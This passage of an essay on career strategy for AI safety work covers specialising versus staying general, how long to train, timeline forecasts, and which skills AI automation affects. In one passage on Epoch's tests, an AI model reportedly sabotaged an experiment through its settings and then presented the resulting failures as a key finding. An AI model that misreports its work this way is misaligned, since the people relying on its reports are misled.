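| Specialist who chose correctly | 10 | None | 9 years at 10 | 100 |
| Specialist who chose wrongly | 2 | 2 years | 7 years at 10 | 72 |
| Generalist | 6 | Half a year | 8.5 years at 10 | 91 |

If p is the specialist's chance of choosing correctly, she can expect

100p + 72(1 − p) = 72 + 28p

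This equals the generalist's 91 when p is 19/28, or about 68%. Below that, the generalist does better.

Compared with a specialist who chose correctly, the generalist loses 4 in the first year and 5 while retraining, for a total of 9. A specialist who chose wrongly loses 8 in the first year and 20 while retraining, for a total of 28. The generalist therefore does better on average if the specialist's chance of choosing wrongly is more than 9/28, or about 32%.

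The answer would be the same over five years or thirty, since all these losses fall in the first three years, but it changes if there is too little time left to retrain. Over two years, the mistaken specialist would spend the whole second year retraining, so she may as well carry on, for a total of 4. The generalist would do 5 in the second year if she retrained and 6 if she didn't, so she carries on too, for a total of 12. A specialist who chose correctly does 20. The specialist can therefore expect 4 + 16p, which equals the generalist's 12 when p is 50%. Since neither of them retrains, the result is the same as if they had never heard the news.

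Assuming that the generalist does 6 a year is rather generous to her, because 6 is halfway between a good choice and a bad one. If she does only 3, her ten-year total falls to 88, and she does better only if p is below 16/28, or 57%. Over two years she should now retrain, because that gives her 8 (3 in the first year and 5 in the second) and carrying on gives her 6. Solving 4 + 16p = 8 shows that she then does better only if p is below 25%.

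The table below varies the other assumptions in the same way. Each row changes only the assumptions listed and keeps the original numbers for the rest, over ten years unless noted.

| Version of the example | The generalist does better if p is below |
|---|---|
| Original | 68% |
| Two years in total | 50% |
| Generalist does 3 a year | 57% |
| Generalist does 3 a year, two years in total | 25% |
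| News arrives after five years | 58% |
| News never arrives | 50% |
| Mistaken specialist retrains in half a year | 31% |
| Mistaken specialist can never retrain | 89% |

How long a mistaken specialist needs to retrain matters most. Someone who could move to another intervention in six months should specialise on quite a weak hunch, whereas someone who could never move would have to be nearly certain. Retraining time depends on how much of the specialist's skill carries over, so Ellen's earlier estimates of the distance between jobs are useful.

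The number of plausible interventions also matters. If there are two and a person picks the more likely one, her chance of being right is at least 50%, so with two years left she can expect to do at least as well by specialising. If there are five and she has no idea which is best, her chance is 20%, and even a generalist who does 3 a year can expect to do better over two years than a specialist.

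People can easily worry too much about this choice. With a 60% chance of being right, the specialist in the original example can expect 88.8 over ten years, only about 2% less than the generalist. With a 65% chance, the difference is under 1%. Someone close to the break-even point could reasonably choose the job she would enjoy more. The choice makes a larger proportional difference when time is short. Over two years, a specialist with a 75% chance can expect 16, a third more than the generalist, and one with a 25% chance can expect 8, a third less.

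### Job choice as an experiment

The generalist in this example gets new information without having to do anything for it. In reality, people often have to take a job to find out whether it suits them or whether the work is useful.

In *Job Matching and Occupational Choice* (1984), the economist Robert Miller treated careers as a version of the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. She must choose between playing the best machine she has found so far and trying one that might be better. In Miller's model, workers tend to begin with riskier occupations, because they can stay if things go well and leave if they don't.

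Suppose a young policy graduate can take a safe job where she will do 6 units of good a year. She could also join an AI evaluation team, where she has a 40% chance of being very good and doing 10 a year. Otherwise she will do 2. The evaluation job averages 5.2, so if she had only a year left to work, she should take the safe job. With ten years, she should try the evaluation job first and switch to the safe job after a year if it doesn't suit her. On average she will then do 73.6 (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 56), compared with 60 if she never tries it. Even if switching took two unproductive years, she would average 66.4.

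So option value can be a reason to specialise early as well as a reason to wait. A person can wait in a general job for information she would get wherever she works. If she can get it only by doing the specialised work, taking a general job first delays her learning it.

The ten-year comparison changes if only specialists find out which intervention matters. The generalist stays at 6 a year and ends with 60, while even a specialist who chose wrongly ends with 72, so specialising is better however unlikely the first choice was to be right. A less extreme assumption is that specialists find out after one year and generalists read about it two years later. The generalist would then do better only if the specialist's chance of being right was below 39%, instead of 68%.

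Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, made a similar distinction for construction projects and other investments that take time to complete. A firm learns how much time, effort and material a project needs only by working on it, but the prices of labour and materials change whether or not the firm has started. Ellen has to spend time with people who run AI experiments to find out whether she can follow arguments about them. If a government closes its AI testing body, she will hear about it from the news wherever she works.

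For workers in general, most of the important new information seems to be about how well they suit the job. *An Estimate of a Sectoral Model of Labor Mobility* (1990) attributes most job changes to a poor match between worker and employer, and far fewer to changes in how industries are doing. It estimates that being able to change jobs raises expected earnings by roughly 8.5% to 13%. A young field such as AI safety probably changes faster than most industries, so information about the field may matter more there. Still, the importance of job fit is a reason to doubt that people can learn most of what they need by watching from outside.

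### What happened to students who chose later

The difference between English and Scottish universities provides something like an experiment on this question. English students apply to study a particular subject while still at school, and most study little else at university. Scottish students typically take several subjects for their first two years and then choose one. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud 2009) compared how often graduates of the two systems went into work unrelated to their degrees.

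Either group could plausibly have switched fields more often. If a degree mainly teaches skills for one field, Scottish graduates should switch more, because they have spent less time on their subject and lose less by leaving it. If studying a subject also teaches students whether it suits them, English graduates might switch more, because they chose with less information and made more mistakes.

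Among people who graduated in 1980, those with Scottish degrees were about 6 percentage points less likely than those with English degrees to start in an occupation unrelated to their field, and about 42% of them did so. Undecided students might choose Scotland because it lets them put off choosing a field, so this estimate relies on where students lived before university. Malamud also looked at Wales, where students specialise as early as in England, and found no difference between Welsh and English graduates. There was also no difference between England and Scotland among people with postgraduate degrees, which are specialised in both countries.

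About 18% of Scottish students changed subject while at university, compared with 7% of English students, so the Scottish students weren't simply more settled. They seem to have corrected more of their mistakes while switching was still easy.

The results for pay are less favourable to waiting. *Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010) used a survey of the same year's graduates and found that people who had switched fields earned about 7% less than others in their first year of work. Six years later the gap had gone. Average pay didn't differ significantly between the English and Scottish graduates at either point. Malamud suggests that the advantages of a better-informed choice and of deeper early training may roughly cancel out. Late choosers may also benefit in ways that pay doesn't measure, such as finding work they like better.

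The comparison is imperfect because England and Scotland differ in other ways, and Scottish employers may care more about hiring people with a relevant degree. In the survey, the difference in switching was no longer statistically significant once Malamud controlled for where people worked, though this result is hard to interpret because people partly choose where to work.

Before the Scottish students specialised, they took courses in several subjects and found out how well they did in each. That is closer to trying three kinds of AI safety work for a few months each than to spending two years in a general management job. Malamud's results therefore support sampling before committing, but they are not evidence that general work is a good way to spend the time before choosing.

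They also suggest that a wrong first choice may set someone back less than it does the mistaken specialist in the example, who loses two full years. But these people were in their early twenties, and most had changed direction before establishing a career.

### How AI safety priorities have shifted

Several AI safety organisations have changed their minds within a few years about which work matters. Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, began by trying to train a language model never to write about people getting injured. It then worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. By the end of 2023 it was concentrating on AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if the model is trying to.

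The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, had worked mainly on the mathematics of building safe AI. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research, because its leaders no longer expected technical work to succeed in time.

Interpretability has remained a major research area, but the tools researchers favour have changed. Many became excited about sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often recognise as concepts. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave them a lower priority.

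Other changes came from employers and governments. OpenAI announced a large team for aligning superhuman AI in July 2023, gave it four years to solve the problem, and disbanded it in May 2024. The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more weight on crime and national security. The American government also dropped "safety" from the name of its equivalent that year. In information security, by contrast, the specialised jobs forecast in 2021 appeared.

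These are some of the best-known changes, so they are a poor guide to how often priorities shift. They do show that some shifts are much harder to adapt to than others. Redwood's researchers changed topic several times without leaving their employer, and they could keep using much of what they knew about running experiments on language models. A specialist in sparse autoencoders could probably learn another interpretability method in a few months. But a mathematician who wanted to follow the Machine Intelligence Research Institute into policy would need closer to the two years in the example.

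Specialising is therefore safer in work that several interventions need, such as running experiments on language models. Ellen can check her own risk by asking what she would do if her intervention went out of favour. If she could name three teams that would want her within six months, her situation is closer to the 31% row of the table than to the 68% row.

Some of this news also came from specialists. DeepMind's team learned the limits of sparse autoencoders by trying to use them, and everyone else could then read the results. Waiting was a good strategy for those readers because other people had already specialized. If every new researcher stayed general until the best method was clear, finding that method would take much longer.

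### Options that nobody uses

All these calculations depend on the generalist moving when the news arrives. If she doesn't, her ten-year total is 60 instead of 91, and the option is worth nothing.

People have many reasons not to move. Ellen might get promoted, take out a mortgage based on her new salary, or start a project she doesn't want to abandon. If a specialist has an even chance of being right, she can expect 86 over ten years. A generalist would need at least an 84% chance of actually moving to do as well.

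That is slightly unfair to the generalist, because it assumes that a mistaken specialist always moves. The generalist would come out ahead again if the two were equally likely to get stuck, but they may not be. A specialist whose work turns out to be nearly useless has a strong reason to leave, and her funders may force her to. A generalist who is doing fairly useful work with colleagues she likes can put off the move for another year without feeling that anything is wrong.

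Ellen should count an option only if she would use it. She can ask what she did the last time she heard about work that seemed more useful than her own. If she made a call or applied for something, she has some evidence that she would move. If she has admired other people's jobs for six years and never applied for one, she should discount the option heavily.

### Ellen's own numbers

Ellen can replace the invented figures with rough guesses of her own. Suppose she is thinking of specialising in running projects for teams that test AI models. She guesses she would do 10 units of good a year if testing turns out to matter, and 5 if it doesn't, since a well-run team usually produces something of value. She guesses she would do 6 in general project work. She thinks she could move from either job to another kind of AI research team in half a year, because most of her work would be the same.

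Over ten years she would do 100 if she specialised and was right, 90 if she specialised and was wrong, and 91 if she stayed general. Specialising is therefore better if testing has more than a 10% chance of mattering. If she would do only 2 a year on a testing team whose work didn't matter, rather than her guess of 5, the threshold would rise to 31%, but she might well think the chance is higher than that too.

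A philosophy student choosing a doctoral topic could do the same calculation and get the opposite answer. If retraining after a mistake took her four years and the other figures matched the original example, she would end with 100 for a right choice and 52 for a wrong one. She would do better to stay general unless her topic had more than an 81% chance of mattering. If she can't be that confident, she could look for a supervisor who would let her try two topics in the first year.

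## Dividing the remaining years between training and direct work

Ellen and the philosophy student both based their calculations on having ten years left, but neither knows how many she has. If AI can do most of people's current work within three years, the student won't finish her doctorate in time to use it. If that takes thirty years, someone who skips training to start at once may spend most of her career doing the job less well than she could have.

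### How long to train

Suppose someone would do 1 unit of good a year if she started work today, and each year of full-time training beforehand would add g to that. She has T years left before her work stops making a difference, and she trains for k of them. She then works for T − k years at 1 + gk units a year, so her total is

total = (T − k)(1 + gk)

More training makes the second bracket bigger and the first one smaller. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best length of training:

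k = T/2 − 1/(2g)

If the answer is negative, she shouldn't train at all. If g is 0.5, two years of training double her yearly output.

| Years left (T) | Best training in years (k) | Total with that training | Total with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 60.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 18 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first month of training takes a month away from direct work and raises her output for all the time that remains. It increases her total output only if she has more than 1/g years left, which is two years here. The formula also never assigns more than half of the remaining time to training, however fast she learns.

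With three years left, the best plan beats no training by only 4%, so the choice between them matters little. A wrong guess about T can reduce her output far more. Someone who plans to train for four years because she expects to have ten, but gets only three, does no direct work at all. Someone who expects three years, trains for six months and turns out to have ten does 11.9 units of work instead of 18. In practice she would lose less, because she could stop working and train again once she saw that she had longer.

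People seldom improve at a steady rate, though, and often learn the most in the first few hours. BlueDot's 30-hour course takes about a sixtieth of a working year, so it is worth taking even for someone with two years left if it raises their output by 1%.

A degree can work the other way, adding little until the student graduates. Suppose a three-year degree raises a student's output from 1 to 4 when she graduates. She should start it if she has more than four years left. If she has already done two of the three years, she should finish if she has more than 16 months left. So a student who hears an alarming forecast in her final year should usually stay and graduate, even if the same forecast would be a good reason for someone else not to enrol.

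### Learning on the job

The formula treats training and work as separate, but most people also get better at a job by doing it. Suppose a year of work adds h to her yearly output, while a year of full-time training adds g. Training is then worth it only if she has more than 1/(g − h) years left, and its best length becomes

k = [(g − h)T − 1] ÷ (2g − h)

If she learns half as fast at work as in training (g = 0.5, h = 0.25), training makes sense only if she has more than four years left, instead of two. With ten years left, she should train for two years instead of four. That would let her do 24 units of work, compared with 22.5 if she started at once, so the decision matters much less than in the earlier case. If she learns four-fifths as fast at work, she should start at once even with ten years left.

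Alex Lawsen, who managed the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, gave similar advice in an interview with the organization from about 2023. He thought that doing a job is often the best preparation for doing it later. If someone wants to be a research engineer and gets an offer from an alignment team she rates highly, she should take it. She would be useful if AI arrived soon and would have learned the right things if it didn't.

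But h varies a lot between jobs. Lawsen was wary of new graduates teaching themselves research alone, because they get little feedback or mentoring and may have trouble explaining the time to a later employer. He was much happier for senior researchers from other fields to do it. A graduate who turns down a good engineering internship for independent work on AI safety could be getting very little training and doing very little to help, even if she feels she has moved from one to the other.

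### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published some of the shortest timelines. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research in that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

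Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of that happening by November was below 4%. They projected the trend forward in several simple ways, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

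METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, so the estimate behind the update is imprecise. The AI Futures Project's views also shifted during the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Redoing a career plan after every update would take a lot of effort. Still, the group publishes its errors in both directions, and the November change came from evidence about how fast a leading company is moving.

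Other people's forecasts vary more. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview from August 2026.

Some expect slower change. In a note added to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours says it now thinks AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most mental work) is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin in August 2026 that his median date was 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the speed of scientific progress, but he couldn't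 rule out its arrival within nine months.

These forecasts concern different events, none of which is exactly T. People may still be able to do useful work for some time after AI takes over research. Lifland and colleagues also want AI companies to pause, which would give everyone more time. But putting the dates into the first formula shows how much the result depends on them.

| Forecast | Rough number of years left | Best full-time training if g is 0.5 |
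|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | 1 | None |
| Clark: probably automated AI research by the end of 2028 | 2 | None |
| 80,000 Hours: AGI between 2030 and 2035 | 4 to 9 | 1 to 3.5 years |
| Ord: median date of 2038 | 12 | 5 years |

A graduate who is unsure how many years she has can choose an amount of training between those in the table. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have three years or ten. If she prepares only for three, by training for half a year, she will do 7.5 units of work on average. If she prepares only for ten, by training for four years, she will average 9, but she will do no direct work if she has only three years. The best compromise, 2¼ years of training, also averages about 9. So someone who learns this fast can reasonably plan only for the longer period once she thinks it is slightly more likely.

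Ord reasons in a similar way about slow projects. He sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who trusts the November forecasts, the same book will probably come too late. Ord also warns against using uncertainty about the date as a reason to carry on as usual.

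### Todd's three scenarios

In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd described three scenarios as part of his advice on timing. In the fastest, people at the leading AI companies are right that they will have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030. In the middle one, they have underestimated the obstacles, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving or become too expensive to scale up, and progress levels off for perhaps several decades. The more time people have, the more useful it is to explore and build career capital.

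Some people argue that everyone should act as though the fastest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's help would count for more. If it was wrong, they could usually change their plans. Todd sees the appeal but thinks this is bad advice for a student who might not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help as a new graduate, so the student may do more good by betting on the middle scenario and accepting the risk that she will be too late.

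Todd suggests looking for the year in which a person would do the most good, given that their ability grows while each bit of help becomes less valuable. The invented numbers below show how this might work for a graduate and a senior official.

| | AI arrives in 2 years | In 6 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Value of each unit of help | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Graduate's ability by then | 1 | 5 | 10 |
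| Official's ability by then | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| **Graduate's expected good** | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| **Official's expected good** | 24 | 17.5 | 6.3 |

The graduate should mostly prepare for the middle scenario, even though the fastest one is the most likely. The official has little left to gain from preparation and should concentrate on the next two years.

Todd was speaking six months before the AI Futures Project's November update. If the graduate now raises the chance of the fastest scenario to 70% and puts the other two at 20% and 10%, her figures become 2.1, 2.0 and 1.0. She no longer has a reason to wait until she is better prepared, but she doesn't yet have much reason to rush either. The official's choice is the same as before, but it is now clearer.

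The training formula's linear growth doesn't suit the official's career very well, because much of her influence probably came with particular promotions. A graduate three years into the same department may still be writing notes for someone else's meetings. A young person who wants to bet on a government career should ask what she could influence after two years as well as after ten.

### Moving into the field in three months

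Todd thought people could get into operations, communications or policy jobs in AI safety within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. In her summary of the interview, Qureshi recommends a guide to making the move in three months by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours. Beard has spoken to hundreds of people who want to work on AI risk, and thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can do it in that time.

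The steps are much the same in both versions. A person starts with a crash course on the main problems, organisations and views about timelines. Beard suggests reading for half an hour a day, which comes to about 45 hours over three months. She then picks a broad kind of work, such as operations or policy, and talks to as many people in the field as she can. Todd suggests she ask each of them what to do next to become the best possible candidate for a particular job in three months. She applies widely for jobs and fellowships, and uses any spare time to produce something she can show an employer.

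Beard has found that nearly all the people he advised who got jobs had followed these steps. That doesn't show how many others followed them and didn't get a job. Marais, the web designer, did most of the same things for six months without finding a paid contract. Todd himself said that many of the jobs are very competitive, and Beard advises people who lack relevant experience to consider working in another job for a year first.

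Someone who already has a useful aptitude could plausibly learn about the field and become a serious candidate in three months, but that is far too short to learn to manage people or run experiments well. Ellen could make the move that fast because she has already built her aptitude over six years at the hospital, so her case isn't evidence against building an aptitude first. A new graduate with neither the skill nor the context shouldn't expect the same result.

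Lawsen's main worry was about people who feel obliged to work on AI immediately. He pointed out that the year when someone can expect to do the most good may be later than the year when AGI is most likely to arrive. A person who needs five years to become useful can't help if AGI arrives in three. He saw students who might have become good researchers taking on organisational work they disliked because it would help slightly sooner. But he thought someone who was brilliant at keeping 500 tasks on track should start organising rather than spend six months thinking about the core of the alignment problem.

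He thought timelines would have to be extremely short before people should give up a better long-term plan for a quick contribution. If AGI were ten years away, he would even consider spending seven or eight of those years preparing, more than the training formula ever gives. The difference comes from his self-described controversial belief that people will do most of the useful alignment work shortly before AGI arrives. In that case, the last two or three years matter far more than the earlier ones, so it makes sense to save one's best work for them.

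If the November forecasts are right, those last years have begun, and Lawsen's reasoning would favour direct work now for everyone who can already contribute. It would still not favour work that someone is badly suited to. 80,000 Hours still thinks that some people trying to do the most good with their careers shouldn't work on AI at all.

A three-month attempt is short enough that many people can make one under any of these forecasts. If Ellen can do most of it in the evenings, she risks little by trying. Todd suggests that people who get no offers spend one or two years learning a useful skill wherever they can learn it best, perhaps at a start-up, in government or on a different cause. This is close to Karnofsky's original advice, but with a shorter deadline. Todd also suggests that people who stay in their present jobs can donate, explain the issue to others or build political support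 for slowing AI development.

### Preparation for an emergency

A person could also prepare more loosely, by staying capable and free to move, and then drop everything when AI reaches a critical stage. Linch praised the capable outsiders of the pandemic in a 2021 comment on Karnofsky's post.

Linch's examples included Youyang Gu's models of how COVID-19 would spread and Patrick McKenzie's work on VaccinateCA, which helped Californians find vaccines. The mRNA vaccines and much of the work on testing were obvious exceptions. People who made fortunes trading cryptocurrency before 2019 had likewise been talented, noticed the opportunity and changed their lives to take it. Linch also had the impression, as an outsider, that fairly junior people were doing much of the most important work in AI safety.

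Generally competent people who take on whatever nobody else is doing well might be valuable in the final period before very powerful AI. Linch thought that working intensely on smaller crises might be better practice for this than spending 5 to 20 years climbing a competitive profession. Working at that pace all the time could be a mistake, though, because a person might be too absorbed to notice a better opportunity.

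Karnofsky counted the AI safety research of the time among the new areas where outsiders could succeed quickly. But he also listed people whose years of preparation would be useful in a crisis. They included senior people in AI companies and governments and people with long experience of large AI models or of the main risks, as well as those who could run large projects or had big audiences.

Max Daniel thought that spotting an opportunity and being ready to act on it were partly skills that people could improve. Some of the successful cryptocurrency traders had been outstanding at something related, such as financial trading or programming. Linch accepted this but knew of others who had done well mostly by flying to Korea a lot and working around its limits on moving money. McKenzie had been very good at promoting software before he helped people find vaccines. These examples suggest that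 outsiders in an emergency often bring an aptitude they spent years developing.

Much of what has happened since fits Karnofsky's view. Todd remembers 80,000 Hours encouraging people to work on AI in about 2015 or 2016, and says those who did are now often senior in nonprofits, safety teams or governments. One of his examples, Jess Whittlestone, studied philosophy and worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team before moving into AI policy, which she now leads at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd may be more likely to remember the people who rose than those who left, but employers' accounts also fit Karnofsky's view. In 2025 they were short of experienced people to supervise juniors, as Lawsen had expected when he argued that good mentors would become more valuable as the field grew.

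Linch's side has some support too. An AI policy researcher wrote in 2026 that they had seen many people go from knowing very little to being leading experts on a narrow question within a year. Many of the questions were so new that nobody had much of a head start, and a focused person could read nearly everything on one of them in a few months. The researcher also thought that both people who had planned for years and people who were simply well placed and quick to react had done well in the early weeks of the pandemic.

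The 2021 argument was about how to spend roughly a decade of preparation. Someone who expects the critical period to begin in 2027 has too little time to build most of the advantages on Karnofsky's list, so she has to ask which ones she already has. Ellen has one of them, the ability to run a large project. She has no audience and no experience with AI models, but she could become useful on a narrow question within months.

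She should also find out how quickly she could leave. If her contract requires three months' notice and she has no savings, "dropping everything" would take at least three months, and she might lose her flat. Asking the hospital about unpaid leave and saving half a year's rent would prepare her better than a practice emergency.

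## Allowing for skills that AI takes over

Even if Ellen can leave the hospital at short notice, one of the skills she would take with her may be losing value. She has been practising turning technical decisions into one-page briefs, which an AI model can now draft in under a minute. Her other aptitude, getting several departments to finish a shared project, looks safer, because even if AI wrote every schedule and reminder, the hospital would still need someone to find out why the pharmacy keeps missing its deadlines.

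### When automation raises the value of a skill

Once AI can do a task cheaply, employers have little reason to pay people much for it. But the related tasks that AI can't yet do can become more valuable, because they now limit how much gets done. In 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, Todd (2025) gives the example of bank tellers. After cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more, and total teller employment rose for about two decades. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Then online banking took over much more of the job, and employment fell.

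When AI speeds up part of a job, the worker's total output grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/f)

where s is the share of her time that this part used to take and f is how many times faster it has become. Todd told Qureshi that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI makes that part three times as fast, a radiologist gets through about 29% more work. Even if it took no time at all, she would get through only 50% more, because she still has to explain results to patients, coordinate with colleagues and decide whether to trust an odd scan. Todd says that employment of radiologists has gone up, and puts their average pay in the United States at about $500,000.

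If AI could instantly do 95% of a radiologist's job, each radiologist could do 20 times as much. Hospitals would hardly want 20 times as many scans, so they would employ fewer radiologists. The number of jobs grows only while demand grows faster than output per worker. Todd expects employment in many jobs to grow before it declines.

Wages can depend heavily on the last few tasks that AI can't do. Todd cites a model of the whole economy by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Under the model's default assumptions, wages rise about tenfold and then collapse in the late 2030s, when AI can do every task. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising.

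### How quickly technical skills date

Technical skills went out of date quickly even before AI could write code. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, David Deming and Kadeem Noray (2020) used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how fast employers' requirements changed in each occupation. In their model, pay growth depends on how much people learn at work and how fast their existing skills become obsolete. American graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but about half of it disappears in the first ten years. Many also move into occupations where requirements change more slowly.

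Other graduates partly catch up with them, but their own pay doesn't fall by half. To use invented numbers, an engineer might start on $70,000 when other graduates earn $50,000, and ten years later earn $108,000 when they earn $90,000. She is still ahead, but she has had to keep learning to stay there. Someone who plans to spend ten years building an engineering aptitude should expect to replace a good part of it along the way.

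In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to look for effects of recent AI on employment. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older people in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

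Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace what people learn from formal education more easily than what they learn from experience. They adjusted the 13% figure for events that affected a whole firm, such as a fall in sales. But a firm that hired too many people during the pandemic might have cut back on junior programmers in particular, so AI may not explain the whole decline.

### What AI safety employers expected in 2025

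The people John Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 expected something similar in AI safety. They thought that within two to five years, organisations would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with research taste, strategic judgement, people skills, and the ability to direct AI systems. Some teams at leading AI companies said how they worked had "completely changed" in three years. They were moving towards agents, AI systems that can build a whole software feature on their own.

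Senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors did, because an experienced engineer can see when AI-written code is poorly designed and tell the system what to change. Juniors often accept the code and build on it, until somebody has to rewrite the result.

Technical organisations still mostly wanted Iterators, who run experiments on an existing research agenda. But a majority expected Connectors, who create the agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Teichman told a reader that AI companies already wanted people closer to a mixture of the two, or Iterators with extremely good research taste.

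The same reader had asked how well MATS's 2024 report on hiring had held up, because people might prepare for Connector and Amplifier jobs that never appeared. Teichman hadn't formally checked, but his impression was that the report had got the general direction right. Employers probably know whom they will try to hire next year, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in five years.

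### AI at real work in late 2026

Epoch has tested AI on real work by trying to automate its own staff's jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

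The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that required judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who had never run such an experiment might well have believed it. By contrast, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that work.

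Epoch tried again in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to leave checking to them. But if the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 percentage points in less than a month, so the remaining 18-point gap is a poor basis for a career.

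The leading AI companies have measured how AI affects their own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant speed-up of AI research from start to finish, although AI has automated some parts of it. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Steering could mean typing one sentence or spending a day on the design, so the figure doesn't show how many engineers Google will need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents are speeding up the company's research, but unevenly. METR estimated a much larger speed-up at Anthropic, and that estimate helped to shorten the AI Futures Project's timelines.

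Results from independent tests are mixed too. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a new test of innovation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. It seems that in late 2026 AI does a large share of technical work, but people still have to decide what it should do and judge whether it has done it properly. Teichman's interviewees expected a move in this direction, and it is already visible about a year after he spoke to them.

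### Todd's criteria for skills that gain value

Todd looks for skills that meet at least two of four criteria, and preferably all of them:

- **AI finds the skill hard.** It might involve messy problems with no clear measure of success, or results that take years to judge, as in building a company. People may also want a human being to do the work, for instance because someone must be legally responsible for it.
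- **People need the skill to put AI to use.** Examples are directing AI systems, checking their work and keeping them secure.
- **The world could use far more of what the skill produces.** Todd files one tax return a year however cheap filing becomes, but people took many more taxis once Uber made them cheaper. Similarly, an AI safety organisation needs only one set of accounts, though it might gladly run ten times as many experiments.
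- **Other people can't learn the skill quickly.** Restaurants may want more waiters as customers get richer, but newcomers can learn the job fairly easily, which holds down the pay.

The first criterion is the least stable. In June 2025, Todd wrote that AI could do software tasks of about an hour. By May 2026, he told Qureshi that it was very good at tasks of several hours. People's preference for a human may also be weaker than it sounds. Most couples would rather have live musicians at their wedding, but many play a recording because it costs much less. If a human check slows everything else down, an organisation also has a strong incentive to remove it.

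These criteria are about what the market will pay for, which can differ from what does good. Expertise in making AI models more capable may meet all four, but Todd warns that this work also increases the risks from AI.

He also told Qureshi that people should start from what a skill is worth today. A student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber just because plumbing is harder to automate, since the pay gap may take a long time to close. For the same reason, someone who could soon be an excellent safety engineer shouldn't give up engineering because it might be worth less in 2030.

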